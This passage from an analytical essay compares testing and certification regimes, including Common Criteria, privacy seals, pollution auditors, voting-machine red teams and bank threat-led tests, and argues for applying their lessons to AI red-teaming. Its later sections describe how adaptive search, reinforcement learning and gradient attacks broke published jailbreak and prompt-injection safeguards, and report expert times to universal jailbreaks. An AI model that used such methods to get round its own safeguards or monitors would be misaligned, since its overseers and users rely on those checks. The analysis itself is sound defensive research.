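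About 41% of the matched vulnerabilities were public before the certification date. Some of these cases may reflect negligence, since even a basic vulnerability analysis includes a search of public sources. In others, the vendor may have already patched the flaw, the flaw may have been outside the target of evaluation, or the match may be wrong. Which explanation applies usually can't be determined from the public documents. At least one vendor took until three years after certification to issue an update fixing three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified.

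The most common flaws in certified products were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, followed by failures to check input properly. Janovsky and colleagues found a similar mix in open-source software. This comparison covers the types of flaw, not their number, so it doesn't show that certified products are as vulnerable as open-source ones.

### Do higher assurance levels go with fewer vulnerabilities?

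The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the products by assurance level and again by number of vulnerabilities, then measures how well the two orders agree. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no tendency either way. If stricter evaluation prevented vulnerabilities, the correlation should be negative.

The correlations cover the overall level and nine of the separate requirements behind it, such as independent testing. Seven of the nine requirements were associated with slightly fewer vulnerabilities, and six with less severe ones. The absolute values of the correlations were at most 0.08 for the number of vulnerabilities and 0.24 to 0.35 for severity.

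| Comparison | Correlation | Variation in ranks explained | Pairs in which the higher-graded product does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level and number of vulnerabilities | −0.02 | 0.04% | 51% |
| Strongest requirement and number | −0.08 | 0.6% | 53% |
| Weakest of the six requirements and severity | −0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| Overall level and severity | −0.28 | 8% | 59% |
| Strongest requirement and severity | −0.35 | 12% | 62% |

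The third column is the square of the correlation. The last column translates it into a bet: given two products with different grades, how often does the one with the higher grade have fewer or milder vulnerabilities? A coin toss would give 50%. (These percentages assume normally distributed data without ties. Most certified products have no recorded vulnerability at all, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

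A buyer who wants fewer vulnerabilities therefore learns almost nothing from the level. The result for severity is more encouraging, although Janovsky and colleagues overstate it somewhat by calling it "strong". It also rests on far fewer products, because average severity can only be calculated for products with known vulnerabilities. The published significance levels imply a sample of about 190 products, compared with 2,927 in the analysis of the number of vulnerabilities.

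The requirement for vulnerability analysis has a correlation of −0.34 with severity, about the same as the requirements for keeping track of versions and components, which both reach −0.35. The assurance levels bundle these requirements together, so a product with more of one usually has more of the others. The data therefore cannot separate their effects or show whether adversarial testing is responsible for the milder flaws.

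One requirement, that vendors commit to a procedure for handling reported flaws, had a slight positive correlation with the number of recorded vulnerabilities (0.06). The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they did not count this as a finding. A likely explanation is that vendors with such a procedure receive and publish more reports, so a higher count would partly reflect good behaviour.

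The results also changed substantially between versions of the analysis. An earlier talk by the same team, *Analyzing the security certifications landscape* (Jančár, Švenda and colleagues, 2022), reported 615 certificates with vulnerabilities, and correlations with grade of −0.12 for the number of vulnerabilities and −0.15 for their severity. The later analysis has 362 such certificates, almost no correlation for number and nearly twice the correlation for severity. The treatment of smartcards may explain part of the change in the correlation for number, since including products with high grades and almost no recorded flaws would make high grades look protective.

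### What else could explain the correlations

Vendors choose their assurance level, and those that choose high levels differ from the rest. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that 97% of smartcards are certified at EAL4 or above, and that smartcards account for 72% of all certificates at those levels. Leaving smartcards out was reasonable, but it removed most of the high-level products from a study of whether high levels help. The United States has dropped the levels, so products certified there since then have no comparable grade.

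The type of product may matter more than the grade. For instance, flaws exploitable over a network get higher severity scores, so products that are rarely connected to one will tend to have lower scores however the laboratory tested them. The published correlations combine all product categories except smartcards.

Somebody also has to notice a vulnerability before it enters the database. Researchers can easily obtain a popular operating system, but may never see a specialised device that only governments buy. If obscure products tend to have high grades, highly graded products will look safer than they are.

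An earlier study, *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* by Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, shows how much the choice of products matters. It concentrated on products at EAL4+ and matched vulnerabilities by hand, which limited that part of the work to databases and operating systems. Among products whose vendors kept their certificates current through the official maintenance process, 25% of the databases and 22% of the operating systems had known vulnerabilities, compared with 85% of databases without maintenance.

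These rates are much higher than the 7% across all certificates in the sec-certs data, probably because researchers scrutinise this software closely and because people find matches that a program misses. The contrast between 25% and 85% is weak evidence that maintenance works. Vendors who maintain certificates may also be the ones who patch promptly. The numbers are also small. A chart of EAL4+ databases in the same paper shows only 13 products, so 85% could mean 11 of them. Kaluvuri and colleagues do not claim that the flaws affected the certified configurations.

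Later work from the sec-certs team examines how certified products depend on one another. *Chain of trust* found that about a dozen components, mostly chips, support more than 10% of all certified products, and Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the finding in a journal article. In a March talk, *sec-certs*, Matyas and Svenda (2026) reported that ten products are inside 16% of active smartcards, down from 23% in November 2023. A flaw in one of these components would spread to about 70% of the products that refer to it. Such components tend to have higher assurance levels, and most are smartcard chips, so the vulnerability statistics are least informative about the products where a missed flaw would do the most damage. The talk gives no newer correlations between assurance levels and vulnerabilities.

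### Vulnerabilities placed outside the scope

A vendor that makes a minor change to a certified product, such as a bug fix, can ask for a maintenance update instead of a new evaluation. The vendor analyzes the bug in an unpublished impact analysis report. Janovsky and colleagues read the documents for 25 updates that followed a vulnerability. For several updates, the documents asserted that the vulnerability was outside the target of evaluation but left the reasons in the unpublished report. Another update changed the manual to ensure that a vulnerable feature, off by default, stayed off.

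These judgements may all be correct, but nobody outside the process can check them, and the vendor chose the boundary of the evaluation. To show how much a boundary can exclude, the researchers cite a certified network camera. Its certification report assumed that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection.

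*Chain of trust* adds that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the scope of their certification rather than fixing the flaw. Narrowing the scope can be justified if the component cannot be updated, but it also means a count limited to vulnerabilities inside the certified scope could fall without any product becoming safer. The sec-certs program avoids this problem by treating the whole product as in scope. This is closer to what customers expect, but it makes laboratories answerable for flaws in parts they never agreed to test.

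### Website seals and adverse selection

The sec-certs data covers only certified products, so the study can compare higher certification levels with lower ones but can't show whether certification is better than none. That question is easier to study with website seals, because most websites don't have one.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular sites, including 924 with a privacy seal from TRUSTe. Edelman rated the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose programs signed up to websites with fresh email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and checked downloads for spyware. Edelman disclosed a seat on the firm's advisory board. Of the sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

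Economists call this adverse selection. It happens when sellers know more about their own quality than buyers do, and the worst sellers gain the most from an offer open to everyone. An honest, well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may gain a lot. If the certifier barely checks applicants, the seal will mostly attract untrustworthy sites. In Edelman's data, an untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal, so a visitor who saw the seal should have more than halved the odds that the site was trustworthy.

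TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify sites that are worse than average as a group. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could follow TRUSTe's privacy rules and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

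BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did not have this problem. It investigated applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy, compared with the 2.5% average. With so few sites, the difference could be due to chance. The stricter checks also made applications slow, few sites joined, and the programme eventually closed to new applicants.

In *Clubbing Seals*, Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues paired 2,238 sites that had seals vouching for their security with 2,238 sites of the same type and similar popularity that did not. They looked for standard protective measures visible from outside and found that the sites with seals did not use them more than the others did. These measures are signs of good practice and not direct tests of robustness, but the result is still a reason not to infer security from a certificate without a comparison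 group.

### How a legal mandate changes the selection

A mandate removes this self-selection. Whether that makes a pass more or less informative depends on which products would have been submitted voluntarily. Suppose there are 1,000 strong and 1,000 weak products, and 95% of the strong ones and 85% of the weak ones would pass the lenient test described earlier. The shares submitted voluntarily are hypothetical.

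| Who takes the test | Strong products that pass | Weak products that pass | Share of passing products that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of strong, 60% of weak | 285 | 510 | 36% |
| Everyone | 950 | 850 | 53% |
| 60% of strong, 30% of weak | 570 | 255 | 69% |

The first row resembles TRUSTe, where a mandate would make a pass stronger evidence. In the last row, careful companies are the most eager to volunteer, as may be true of some expensive certificates, so a mandate would weaken a pass as evidence.

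A mandate solves BBBOnLine's problem, since companies cannot avoid a strict test by opting out. They may still look for a lenient tester if the law lets them choose one. Voluntary schemes still have selection effects, so signatories of the European watermark code may be more careful than other companies, or may have more to gain from signing.

Legal thresholds could also provide the comparison group that the Common Criteria data lack. For example, the EU AI Act's adversarial testing duty generally applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Researchers could run the same attacks on models just above and just below that threshold and see whether the models subject to the duty resist them better.

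## Studies comparing ways of choosing, paying and instructing testers

A legal mandate stops vendors from avoiding a test, but a weak product may still pass if its vendor can choose the tester. Anderson and Fuloria compare testing laboratories with the competing companies that sell A-levels, the exams British pupils take when they leave school. Schools tend to pick the exams they think easiest, and by 2007 the head of one exam company admitted that declining standards were a problem. Murdoch and colleagues expect vendors to behave like the schools and prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business this way. They might say so even if it were untrue, so the complaint is weak evidence of how much leniency results from letting vendors choose.

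### Whether schemes keep laboratories strict

The usual reply is that the government scheme makes the final decision on each certificate, and that a laboratory that keeps doing poor work can lose its licence.

Both checks have limits. Reviewers rely mainly on the laboratory's own account, so they are more likely to catch a missing test than one done with little effort. In the Ivanti evaluation, the reviewers issued the certificates without knowing about a vulnerability that the vendor had disclosed 15 days earlier.

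Anderson and Fuloria wrote in 2009 that they knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its licence, however many vulnerabilities people later found in products it had evaluated. Murdoch and colleagues said much the same in 2012. One reason may be that disciplining a laboratory embarrasses those who run the scheme. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours at the wheel. The British and German governments thought the French proposals were insecure. The French then wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government let the French win rather than challenge the evaluation and undermine confidence in its own laboratories.

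The claim about licences is at least 14 years old and describes only what the researchers knew, so it can't be treated as a current count. Lists of licensed laboratories can't settle the question either, because a laboratory may leave a list by closing, merging or giving up the work. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Ciber, a laboratory that US federal officials temporarily barred from approving new voting systems.

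### A randomised trial with pollution auditors

Cases like these can't show that the payment arrangement caused the leniency. That requires changing the arrangement for some companies but not others, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards much like those of a certification scheme. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average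 for an audit. A proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, and most of the plants were textile plants. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

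- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

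Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, whose auditors had not expected this. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them narrowly, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

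These results give a rough estimate of the number that certificates leave out, which is how often a failing product passes.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings the auditor reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Violations reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reported pass was true | 66% | 92% |

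The first row comes from the repeat measurements. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Pollution varies from day to day, which probably explains some of the disagreement between the audits and the repeat measurements. Still, a pass under the old system raised the probability that a reading was compliant only from 56% to 66%.

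Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the reformed plants than at the others, so the result doesn't depend on the reform having attracted better auditors. This is the best evidence in this field that laboratory capture comes from how testers are chosen, paid and instructed, and that it can change when those arrangements change.

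Pollution also fell at the reformed plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that figure comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations. Honest testing may therefore change little if failing has few consequences.

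The trial introduced the reforms as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Unless somebody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without doing more. With checks alone, auditors who wanted the plant's business next year would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just when payment for accuracy began, which is some evidence that it helped on its own, but the researchers did not randomise that part separately.

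The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI, since an AI company that hires its own red team has the same reasons to prefer a gentle one, but its size may differ. Gujarat's auditors were selling cheap reports in a crowded market, while AI companies have few qualified testers to choose from, and those testers have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American financial history suggests this isn't enough.

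The repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI testing. Competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but red teams may find different flaws in the same model even when they are equally competent. If a second team finds a flaw that the first missed, that doesn't prove the first was lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal that might help, in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, that could mean planting a known weakness in a copy of the system before giving it to the testers.

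### California attacks its certified voting machines

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who knew what to measure, red-teamers have to decide what to look for, so their instructions may matter as much as their pay. A review of voting machines in California gives some evidence on this, because it used a very different kind of test on systems that had already passed federal testing.

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned University of California researchers to examine voting systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. UC Santa Barbara, which supplied one of the teams, noted that 43 of the state's 58 counties used these systems. Blaze's *California voting systems code review now released* puts the number of researchers at 42. Some read the source code, some tried to break into the machines, and others studied the documentation or checked whether disabled voters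 could use the equipment. They had access to the machines, the source code and whatever technical information the state held.

The team attacking the Sequoia system had only four weeks, from 12 June to 10 July. The team reading Diebold's documents received two long-awaited technical packages on 13 July, a week before its report was due.

Bishop and Wagner (2007), in *Risks of E-voting*, report that the researchers they led found serious vulnerabilities in all three voting systems they examined. Many came from elementary mistakes. One manufacturer had used its own name as a built-in password. On some systems, a voter could introduce malicious code in under a minute while voting, and the code could spread through the county's central computers to every other machine.

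Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, describe bypassing the system's physical and software protections. Before an election, officials switched Sequoia's touchscreen machine into a special mode to check that it counted correctly. The researchers wrote malicious software that detected this mode, so it could pass every check by counting correctly and then miscount votes on election day.

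The vendors objected that the review was unrealistic because experts had worked for weeks in a laboratory with source code and without the guards, procedures and observers of a real election. The objection has some merit, since *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) confirms that the attackers made no assumptions about procedures that might have stopped them. The conclusion that all three systems could be compromised applies under those conditions. But it would be hard to stop a voter who needs less than a minute for an attack with procedures alone. Access to source code also does not explain why the results differed from those of the federal tests, because vendors had to give the code to the federal laboratories too.

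### Who paid and what they asked for

Under the federal system, as under the Common Criteria, the vendor hired the laboratory. Diebold hired Wyle, mainly for hardware, and Ciber, for most of the software. *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007), written for the California review, compared the two laboratories' reports. Wyle described its methods and results in detail. Ciber's report on the program that ran elections and counted the votes was 16 pages long, consisted mostly of generalities taken from the federal standard, and gave no basis for judging what Ciber had tested. Hoke and Kettyle thought the reports by the state's own earlier testers were far better than Ciber's.

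The same vendor paid both laboratories to apply the same standard, so payment alone can't explain the difference between them. Even Wyle's careful report listed requirements that Wyle had not tested, including protection of the vote data against tampering during an election.

Weak standards don't fully explain why testing missed flaws. The federal standard banned software that interprets new commands as it runs, except under certain security conditions, and Vigna and colleagues found a fully working interpreter of this kind in Sequoia's touchscreen machine. A laboratory checking the machine against the standard should have caught it.

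Public funding did not guarantee a thorough test. Before the state review, the firm Pacific Design Engineering had evaluated the Sequoia system for Alameda County. It found several weaknesses but called the system "inherently secure", partly because the voting machines did not use a publicly available operating system that attackers could study. Vigna and colleagues found that the machine's private operating system made their attack easier to develop because its memory layout was simple.

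A commercial laboratory could also do well with different instructions. In October 2007, two experts from atsec and a colleague from a state contractor attacked a fourth system, InkaVote Plus, for California. atsec was accredited for Common Criteria and FIPS 140 testing. Its *InkaVote Plus Red Team Security Penetration Test* (2007) describes open-ended instructions to consider colluding insiders and well-funded attackers. In six days, the team removed and replaced tamper-evident seals without leaving a trace. They also changed an election's settings so that the machine no longer warned people who had voted for too many candidates.

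| Testers | System | Client | Task | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciber | Diebold software | Vendor | Check against federal standard | Recommended approval |
| Wyle | Diebold hardware | Vendor | Check against federal standard | Recommended approval |
| Pacific Design Engineering | Sequoia | Alameda County | Evaluate security | Secure, with precautions |
| University teams | Diebold, Hart, Sequoia | State | Open-ended attack | All three compromised |
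| atsec and contractor | InkaVote Plus | State | Open-ended attack | Compromised |

The table covers only a handful of cases involving different systems, and nobody assigned the testers at random. The university researchers also stood to gain from finding flaws, which biased them in the opposite direction, though others can check a working attack more easily than a claim of security. Still, the table suggests that telling testers to break in matters at least as much as who pays them. Federal advisers had already reached a similar view. In 2005, a technical committee asked NIST to draft standards requiring open-ended attacks on voting systems, and Kelsey (2006), in *Issues in Open Ended Vulnerability Testing*, began working out how to conduct them.

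Open-ended testing has a drawback as well. Every system failed, so the results did not tell counties which one to buy. If AI safeguards also tend to fall to a determined attacker, a regulator will need to know how much time, skill and access each attack took. atsec tried this by scoring its attacks on the Common Criteria points scale. Getting into the machine scored 10, and reading critical information from an election disc scored 4, low enough to fail a product at every level of vulnerability analysis. (atsec warned that these were not formal Common Criteria findings.)

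The teams also published their conclusions but kept the details of the attacks in confidential reports, much as California's AB 3211 would have required AI companies to do.

### What happened to the vendors and to Ciber

Bowen withdrew approval from the three systems on 3 August 2007 and restored it the same day with conditions. These included tighter security and audits after each election, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. Counties needed voting equipment for 2008, so systems that failed the test were restricted rather than removed. InkaVote Plus lost its approval because its vendor, ES&S, had not complied with the review, according to Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*. atsec later attacked the system and found many flaws, but the California Secretary of State still gave it conditional approval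 in January 2008.

Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems by 2006, when the federal Election Assistance Commission took over the accreditation of laboratories and sent an assessor to inspect Ciber. According to *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007), the commission then required Ciber to develop its own standardised tests, stop relying on test plans suggested by manufacturers, and make sure that somebody had carried out every required test. If Ciber had been letting vendors suggest how to test their own products, that was a very direct form of laboratory capture.

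The commission did not warn local election officials. InternetNews' *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab* reports that Ciber could still certify software patches in the meantime. The public found out in January 2007, when *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007) reported that the commission had temporarily barred Ciber from approving new machines.

Ciber made significant changes but did not fix everything, and in June the commission ended its application for interim accreditation. The official reason was narrower. Davidson (2007), who chaired the commission, told state officials that Ciber had failed to report a change in key staff after two employees went to work for Wyle. Ciber also had an application pending under the permanent programme, so this was not quite the revocation that Anderson and Fuloria had been looking for. The case does suggest that inspecting a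 laboratory can reveal things that are not in its reports.

The commission also restricted how vendors could use laboratories. In September 2007 it sent Sequoia a notice of noncompliance for contracting with two laboratories, according to Route Fifty's *EAC halts certification of e-voting system* (2007). Such a rule makes it harder for a vendor to pressure one laboratory by turning to another, but the vendor still chooses the first one.

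### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have gone further and made open-ended attacks a regular part of supervision. The Bank of England introduced its CBEST programme in 2014, and the European Central Bank and national central banks followed with a common framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made this kind of test a legal duty from January 2025. Institutions selected by supervisors must normally take the test at least once every three years.

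These are called threat-led tests because they start from research into who would attack this particular bank and how. Under DORA, a test runs as follows:

1. A small control team inside the bank prepares the test in secret, so that the bank's defenders don't know it is coming. The team identifies critical functions, such as payments, and the systems behind them, including any that suppliers run. The supervisor has to validate the scope.
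2. An outside intelligence firm studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios, and the control team selects at least three.
3. The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that the inner defences get tested too.
4. Attackers and defenders write reports and go through the attack together. The bank draws up a plan to fix what they found, and the supervisor issues an attestation.

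The bank still chooses and pays the testers. The largest banks must use external testers. Other institutions may use their own staff if the supervisor agrees, but must use external testers for every third test. External testers need relevant experience, references and insurance. Under CBEST, banks similarly choose from accredited firms and agree the scope with the regulator.

Laboratory capture should be a smaller problem here than in product certification, because there is no pass for the bank to buy. The attestation confirms that the test followed the rules but doesn't assess the bank's security, and TIBER-EU explicitly has no pass or fail. A bank also loses its own money if real attackers get in. It may still hope for few findings, since they lead to expensive repairs and awkward questions, but the supervisor's control over the scope makes it hard for the bank to leave out its weakest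 critical system.

Outsiders learn very little from threat-led testing. The Bank of England publishes summaries of common weaknesses, such as poor password practices and unpatched systems, without naming the banks. Customers can't use the summaries to compare banks, and without a comparison group the summaries can't show whether tested banks suffer fewer breaches. The secrecy is easier to defend than it was for voting machines, because a published flaw in a live payment system could be exploited the same day. But the secrecy also means the case for this testing rests mostly on its design and on the judgement of supervisors who have seen the results.

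Several parts of the design would suit AI. A regulator could approve the scope of a red-team test, and researchers could base the attacks on how people actually misuse AI systems. The company could run the test without telling its monitoring staff, to see whether they notice an attack. The leg-up could be a version of the system with one safeguard switched off, to see whether the next one stops the attack.

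AI companies, though, have less reason than banks to want a tough test, because most of the damage falls on other people when somebody strips a watermark or talks a model into giving harmful help. The people who need the result are also different. A banking supervisor can read the full report and order repairs, but an editor looking at a suspicious photograph would learn almost nothing from an attestation that the watermark's maker had completed a test.

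## Experiments on AI safeguards: fixed attack lists against adaptive attackers

California's voting machines did much worse in open-ended attacks than in checks against a standard, but different people ran the two kinds of test. AI safeguards allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can test the same software with both a fixed list of attacks and an adaptive attacker, then count how often each succeeds.

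Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published safeguards in this way. Some defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful help from a model. Others defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it works against its user. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the safeguards.

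### How the retests worked

The automated attacks all ran in a loop in which a program proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. In the search version, an AI model kept varying the most successful attacks so far. The reinforcement learning version trained the attacking model to write better attacks. A third version used the target model's internal calculations to work out which words to change. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the safeguards by hand.

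For each safeguard, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because the programs that usually grade such tests can also be fooled.

| How the safeguard works | Safeguard | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
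| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

The table is not a ranking, since the researchers mostly kept each safeguard's original benchmark and the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

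The sample also has a selection effect, because researchers tend to publish safeguards that did well in their own tests. The study therefore can't show how many weak safeguards the fixed lists had already weeded out. But none of the 12 safeguards turned out to be robust, so a good result on such a list was poor evidence of robustness against a determined attacker.

### Why the same safeguard scores 1% and 95%

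Spotlighting marks the text a model should trust and tells the model to focus on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material so the model doesn't lose track of the request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, the ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these safeguards, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

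Part of the gap comes from what the two figures count. The low one is the share of ready-made attacks that worked. The high one is the share of targets for which the search ended with a working attack, however many it discarded on the way. Persistence alone could account for a gap this large. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be:

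1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The search also used failed attacks to improve later ones. Both safeguards emphasise the user's task, which helps against attacks that distract the model from it. The search found attacks that presented the malicious action as part of that task, so the extra emphasis did not stop them. A list written before the safeguard existed would include such an attack only by luck.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew how the safeguard worked and had plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether each safeguard could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a safeguard does not provide real security if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it within a day.

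They varied how much the attacker could see, from only the model's final answer to all of its internal workings. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the safeguard and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Against the filters, the attacker also saw a confidence score for each attempt. Anyone can get these scores from a downloadable filter, but a closed product may reveal only that it blocked a request.

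Security researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. In 2018 and again in 2020, teams that included some of the same people broke published defences against doctored pictures, using variants of known, simple attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed set of doctored pictures gave little protection against new ones. Generating new attacks throughout training helped, but only against the kinds of attack used. Nasr and colleagues think testing has since become worse, because developers of language model safeguards often reuse lists of old jailbreaks or run standard attack programs without adapting them.

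### What 1,000 failed attacks prove

If a company tries 1,000 independent attacks on its product, each with a success rate of p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^1,000, as with randomly chosen known-answer tests. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so if none of the attacks works, the company can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. But at a 0.3% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 230 attempts.

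More importantly, the calculation covers only attacks from the same source as the 1,000. Testing Spotlighting with more attacks like those on the AgentDojo list would have made the 1% figure more precise, but no closer to 95%.

Like the 80 chip evaluations that missed EUCLEAK, the attacks in a fixed list may not be independent. If a list contains 1,000 prompts but only 20 distinct techniques, and a safeguard that stops one version of a technique stops every version, the effective sample size is 20.

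| Distinct techniques among 1,000 failed attacks | Highest success rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 5 | 45% |

A company that reports only the number of prompts therefore leaves out the number of techniques, which matters more. Even that number is useful only if real attackers choose from the same range of techniques, and adaptive attackers deliberately look for others.

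### Measuring the effort instead

When every product fails a test, as California's voting machines did, the result doesn't help anyone choose between them. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON, but these counts don't show which safeguard was harder to beat because they leave out how many hours attackers spent on each.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they found one in every system they tested.

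The time needed for an attack differed greatly, however. On one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that got answers to forbidden biological questions. On another, released six months later, getting such answers took more than seven hours and required a new technique. A curious amateur might manage the first attack but would probably give up on the second.

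Chance can greatly affect a single measurement. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in each further hour of searching. The times for two equally strong systems would then differ by a factor of k or more with probability 2 ÷ (k + 1), which is 67% for a twofold difference, 33% for a fivefold one and 5% for a fortyfold one. AISI's fortyfold difference is therefore reasonably good evidence that the later system was stronger, but the difference between six hours and seven is little evidence that one system is stronger than another.

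That matters for the latest figures, from 2026:

| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in AISI's 2025 comparison | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later system in the same comparison | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, which also reports that OpenAI later updated its safeguards, but that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

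The rows in the table aren't comparable enough to show that progress stopped in 2026. The later tests covered a different kind of misuse. AISI also had unusual access to GPT-5.6, including the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. An attacker without this information would probably have needed longer.

The effort needed to break a model also varies widely within a single product. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A company could truthfully advertise only the five-hour figure, which would be a clear case of narrow scoping. Buyers can't infer robustness from a model's general ability either. AISI found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the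 variation in how well models resisted attack, and that robustness depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its safeguards.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that accounts for how much effort an attacker needs. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that requires months of specialist work scores 0 on the last measure, while one already posted online gets the maximum score.

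This resembles the Common Criteria points table, but usefully adds what the attacker gains. The same jailbreak can also become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. That jailbreak would have been severe in 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would rank at level 0 today.

### Evidence that safeguards are improving

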